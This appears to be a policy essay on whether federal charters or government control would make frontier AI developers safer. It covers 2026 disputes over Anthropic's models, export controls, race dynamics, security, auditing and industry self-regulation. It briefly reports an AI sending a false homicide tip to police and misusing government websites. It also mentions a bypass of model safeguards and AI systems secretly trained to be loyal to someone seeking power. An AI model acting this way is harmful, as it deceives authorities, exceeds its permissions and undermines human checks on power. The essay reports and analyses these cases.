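| Proposal feature | Main constitutional objection | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory federal charter added to a state certificate | Exceeds the commerce power | Weak |
| Federal charter that replaces the state certificate | Invades state power over corporations | Moderate |
| Approval of each large company by Congress | Bypasses the president or punishes a named company | Weak for approval by ordinary law, moderate for a law closing one company |
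| Price control and equal access | Deprives owners of a fair return | Weak unless the overall return is too low |
| Separation of AI from cloud and other businesses | Takes property | Weak if owners have time to sell |
| Compulsory sharing of safety methods | Takes trade secrets | Weak for new methods, moderate for existing ones |
| 50% tax paid in stock | Takes property, or is a direct tax not divided by population | Strong |
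| Federal tests before release | Prior restraint on speech | Moderate, weaker with narrow grounds and fast appeals |
| Rules on a model's political answers | Controls speech | Strong |
| Emergency shutdown | Denies a hearing | Weak if a hearing follows quickly |
| Removal protection for heads of the charter authority | Limits the president's executive power | Very strong after *Slaughter* |
| A few public-interest directors | Turns the company into part of the government | Weak |

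## Whether government control would make AI developers safer

In 2026 the federal government barred Anthropic from military work, forced it to withdraw two models for most of the second half of June, and asked OpenAI to limit a release. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI developers, so officials used laws written for other purposes or made requests. These episodes are the best available evidence of how officials might use a charter.

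### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not at first treat those terms as a security risk, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting.

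In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with labeling it a danger.

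Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two procurement laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. They also had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and the company could neither monitor the models nor switch them off once the Pentagon was running them. The official leading the negotiations had written to Anthropic on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, that the two sides were "very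 close".

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had traced one such incident to a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced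 its own restrictions.

After the September decision, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling still blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

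Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. More worryingly, Hegseth tried to use the Pentagon's buying power to cut Anthropic off from private customers. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's warning that others could face similar punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A government that also controlled charters could threaten developers more strongly.

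### The block on Mythos and the limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing frontier models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic ten days later, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, used its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

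*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. The immediate cause seems to have been a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow method, and that in the demonstration it reviewed, the method found minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but Lutnick's letter gave no technical details that outsiders could check.

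The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone using Fable sees its answers but not its code or weights. The government could reply that a foreign developer might train a copy on enough of those answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

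On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days later, it dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A customer had sued only on June 23, so a court had little time to rule on the block before it ended.

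Also on June 26, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step at the government's request. Officials used no formal legal power, but OpenAI had just seen them take a competitor's models off the market.

### The unpublished framework and the equity proposals

By October the administration had a framework for handling new models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Cooperation is voluntary under the June order, so the government does not legally approve or reject releases, but after what happened in June a developer might well wait for informal approval.

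The administration's commitment to voluntary rules also has limits. Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and improperly interacted with government websites. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House responded by declaring it "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair the harm.

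Sam Altman has floated giving the government 5% of OpenAI through a sovereign wealth fund. The plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress. The government set a recent precedent in 2025 when it acquired roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel, partly in exchange for grants it had already promised. Altman wants to share the industry's wealth, and a small shareholding would give the government little say over safety. It would also create a smaller conflict of interest than Senator Sanders's plan to take half of each company. If a delayed release reduced a developer's value by $100 billion, the government would lose $5 billion with a 5% stake and $50 billion with a 50% stake. Anthropic has instead pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would give the government no stake in its profits.

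| Action | Legal power | Stated ground | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk | Two procurement laws | Security of military systems | Lin found political retaliation, but the appeals court did not |
| Ban on Anthropic across the government | Presidential directive | National security | Lin found political retaliation |
| Block on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export control law | Misuse by foreign military intelligence | Whether using a model counts as an export, and how serious the weakness was |
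| Limits on the release of GPT-5.6 | None, since OpenAI agreed to a request | Cybersecurity | How free OpenAI was to refuse |
| October framework | Unclear, since the text is unpublished | Security, while promoting innovation | Which models it covers |
| 5% of OpenAI | None yet | Sharing wealth | Whether Congress would approve it |

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting its models too much, while the Commerce Department acted because it thought a model's restrictions were too weak. Anyone who wants government control of AI developers for safety reasons therefore has to say which officials would be in control and what their goals would be.

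### Race pressure

Supporters of government control usually start from the claim that competition makes developers cut corners. There is some evidence for this. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that all three top developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build a powerful AI. In a simple case, there are two teams, and both know the size of the leader's lead, Δ. The lead is measured on a scale where a team gains 1 by skipping every precaution. Each team chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out safe. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures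 the hostility between the teams.

If the leader chooses *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ. That gives it a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it holds back, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore hold back only if

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can take only limited precautions without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, it takes 40% of full precautions. If the lead doubles to 0.4 at the same level of hostility, it takes 80%.

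The best argument for merging the American developers into one project is that the merged project would have a longer lead over its nearest rival. The American developers are so close together that each has little room for caution, whereas the best Chinese models are some months behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which predicted that the government would take charge of AGI development. He thought a comfortable lead over China would give the United States time to deal with safety problems.

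But the merger could also increase *e*. China might see a single government project as a military threat and spend more to catch up, which would also shorten the lead. A 2024 Forethought analysis, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, found the effect on racing unclear for this reason. It opposed centralisation, mainly because one project would concentrate so much power.

A government might also choose not to use its lead to improve safety. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after engineers had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. No commercial competitor was forcing NASA to launch, but the presidential commission on the disaster found that the agency had been under pressure to keep to an ambitious schedule. Hegseth's demands that Anthropic quickly accept fewer limits on military AI also suggest that a government might put other goals ahead of safety.

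A charter could reduce race pressure without a merger by setting minimum precautions for every developer. No American company could then gain on another by skipping them. The rules would shorten the lead over China, but the loss might be small. If testing took one month and the lead was six months, five would remain. Accepting that loss seems better than creating a monopoly whose managers could decide for themselves how careful to be.

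### Security and secrecy

The government may well be better than developers at protecting models from foreign spies. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five levels of security. Only the highest was meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Those agencies can investigate employees more thoroughly than a company can and have secret intelligence about planned attacks.

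Governments have also had serious security failures. Klaus Fuchs passed details of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project. In 2017, hackers published tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals. A single AI project would have fewer sites to guard, but a thief who got in could steal the most advanced models in the country.

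Developers can have good security without the government owning or running them. Anthropic, a private company, passed the Pentagon's vetting for top secret work. A charter could set a security standard and let intelligence agencies test each developer's defences by trying to break in.

Government control could bring too much secrecy, especially if officials classified the research. In December 1949 the government's plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, deliberately released radioactive iodine as part of an experiment in detecting Soviet plants. People living nearby did not learn of it until 1986. Employees of a classified AI project could be prosecuted for warning the public about a dangerous model.

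Secrecy could also shut out useful testers. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups helped test its safeguards. Conner notes that the October framework leaves it unclear whether developers may share models with foreign governments. If they may not, the institute could no longer examine American models before release. A charter should keep weights and working attack methods secret, but it shouldn't let officials hide safety test results just because they are embarrassing.

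### Whether officials know enough

Government officials will usually know less about a model than the people who built it. They can hire experts, though, and Anthropic says it spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government before the launch. But the June block suggests that the government can employ excellent engineers and still act without consulting them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

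Congress could require a written technical finding from the government's own testers before any official blocks a model. This would not guarantee a good decision. The procurement law that Lin considered already required Hegseth to consult other officials and consider milder measures, and the Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors. But because those requirements were specific, Anthropic could enforce them in court.

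### Elected officials and company founders

A serious argument for public control of a technology that could affect everyone is that voters can remove a president but not Altman or Anthropic's founders. In the Pentagon case, the appeals court's majority thought the president and the defence secretary, not a contractor, should weigh the risks of military AI. Thayer (2026) makes a similar point for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a vendor of essential military technology reserving control over lawful uses of it.

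However, advanced AI could weaken the other checks on a president, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems loyal to one leader did this work, refusals would matter much less. The danger would be greater if only a few people had access to the most capable systems, or if someone had secretly trained those systems to be loyal to particular people.

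A company's leaders could attempt this too, so private control is not a safeguard in itself. But a president already commands the armed forces. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, that are among those where AI could most directly replace people who might disobey. The Pentagon answered that it wanted only lawful uses, which is less reassuring if the law does not yet cover what AI can do.

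Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that limits these uses. The law would bind the president and apply to every supplier, so the government could not avoid the limits by switching to a more accommodating company. It would also have more democratic authority than either Anthropic's contract or Hegseth's order. Much of the argument for elected control supports legislation but gives little support to letting one official decide case by case.

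Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is sceptical of government control more generally. He argued in a 2023 study of existential risk that sweeping controls on computing could themselves gravely threaten freedom, and he prefers flexible standards, existing laws and court cases to requiring permission in advance. The June block supports his worry that officials with a broad power will use it abruptly. His approach works well when a victim can sue after an accident, but it offers little protection against an accident that kills thousands of people. A narrow power to stop releases that could cause such an accident, with firm limits on its use, would address more of the danger than Thierer's approach and carry less risk than a general power to supervise AI.

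### Published criteria and quick appeals

A government power to block AI releases should have published criteria. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the legal process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. ARI also wants a defined procedure for restricting a model, and penalties that do not depend on political whims.

The law could compare each new model with those already on sale. Under that rule, Commerce could have blocked Fable 5 only by showing that it gave attackers substantially more help than competing models did. But the rule could let danger build up gradually. If each new model could offer 10% more help than the last, ten releases would raise the level of help to about 2.6 times the original. The law would also need a fixed limit, such as a ban on models that give practical help with making a biological weapon, that applied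 however much help competing models gave.

Judges can check whether officials have followed the criteria, but a ruling can take months. Lin issued a preliminary order protecting Anthropic within about a month of the February ban. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, and it did not rule on the designation itself until late September. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that, in refusing, the judges gave more weight to military needs in wartime than to financial harm to one company. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. An AI statute could restore that review, require a hearing within days, and let judges and cleared experts see secret evidence. A model under review should normally stay off the market until the hearing, because a few days of lost sales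 are easier to make up for than a catastrophe.

### Who appoints the regulators

Fixed, staggered terms would normally keep a new president from choosing every regulator at once. They offer much less protection now that the president can dismiss most regulators at will.

Splitting appointments between the president and Congress also has limits. Congressional leaders originally chose four of the Federal Election Commission's six voting members. The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that people chosen this way could not enforce the law, but could still investigate and report. Congress could therefore appoint some members of a body that tests models and publishes the results, while a separate official decided whether to block a release. A president could overrule the testers, but only in public.

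### Independent verifiers

ARI would have the government do the testing at first, because an independent industry of AI auditors does not yet exist. The government would later hand some of the work to private firms it had approved, and it would keep the power to act if those firms failed.

Auditors' honesty depends a great deal on who hires them. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution.

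The same method could work for AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the regulator would assign a verifier to each model and repeat some of its tests. A verifier would then gain nothing by pleasing the developer. It might still try to please the government, especially if officials could quietly stop giving it work, so assigning verifiers at random would be safer than letting officials choose them.

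### The developers' plan to govern themselves

The leading developers prefer less government control. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company were working on versions of a self-governing structure in October 2026. Trump had approved a basic, voluntary framework in which companies would regulate themselves, and perhaps each other, without formal government monitoring.

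Self-government by the developers has advantages. They have the best engineers, could update their standards in weeks, and would not have to give a president control of their models. But a company could leave when the rules became expensive to follow. Members might also enforce the rules leniently so that others would be lenient with them, or write standards that a smaller competitor could not meet.

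The nuclear industry has had more success with self-regulation than most industries. Its companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that the institute's inspections worked partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may have a similar interest in each other's safety.

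Rees also describes Peach Bottom, a badly run plant in Pennsylvania. The institute criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then complained to the owner's board in much stronger terms, and senior executives left. The industry's inspectors had seen the problem, but the owner dealt with it only after the government used its power to close the plant.

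Brokerage firms work under a more formal version of this arrangement. Almost all firms that deal with the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules and disciplines its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves those rules and can overturn the penalties. Congress could likewise require every frontier AI developer to join an industry body. A public regulator would approve the body's standards and keep the power to stop a release. Developers would do most of the technical work, but none could avoid a rule by leaving the body.
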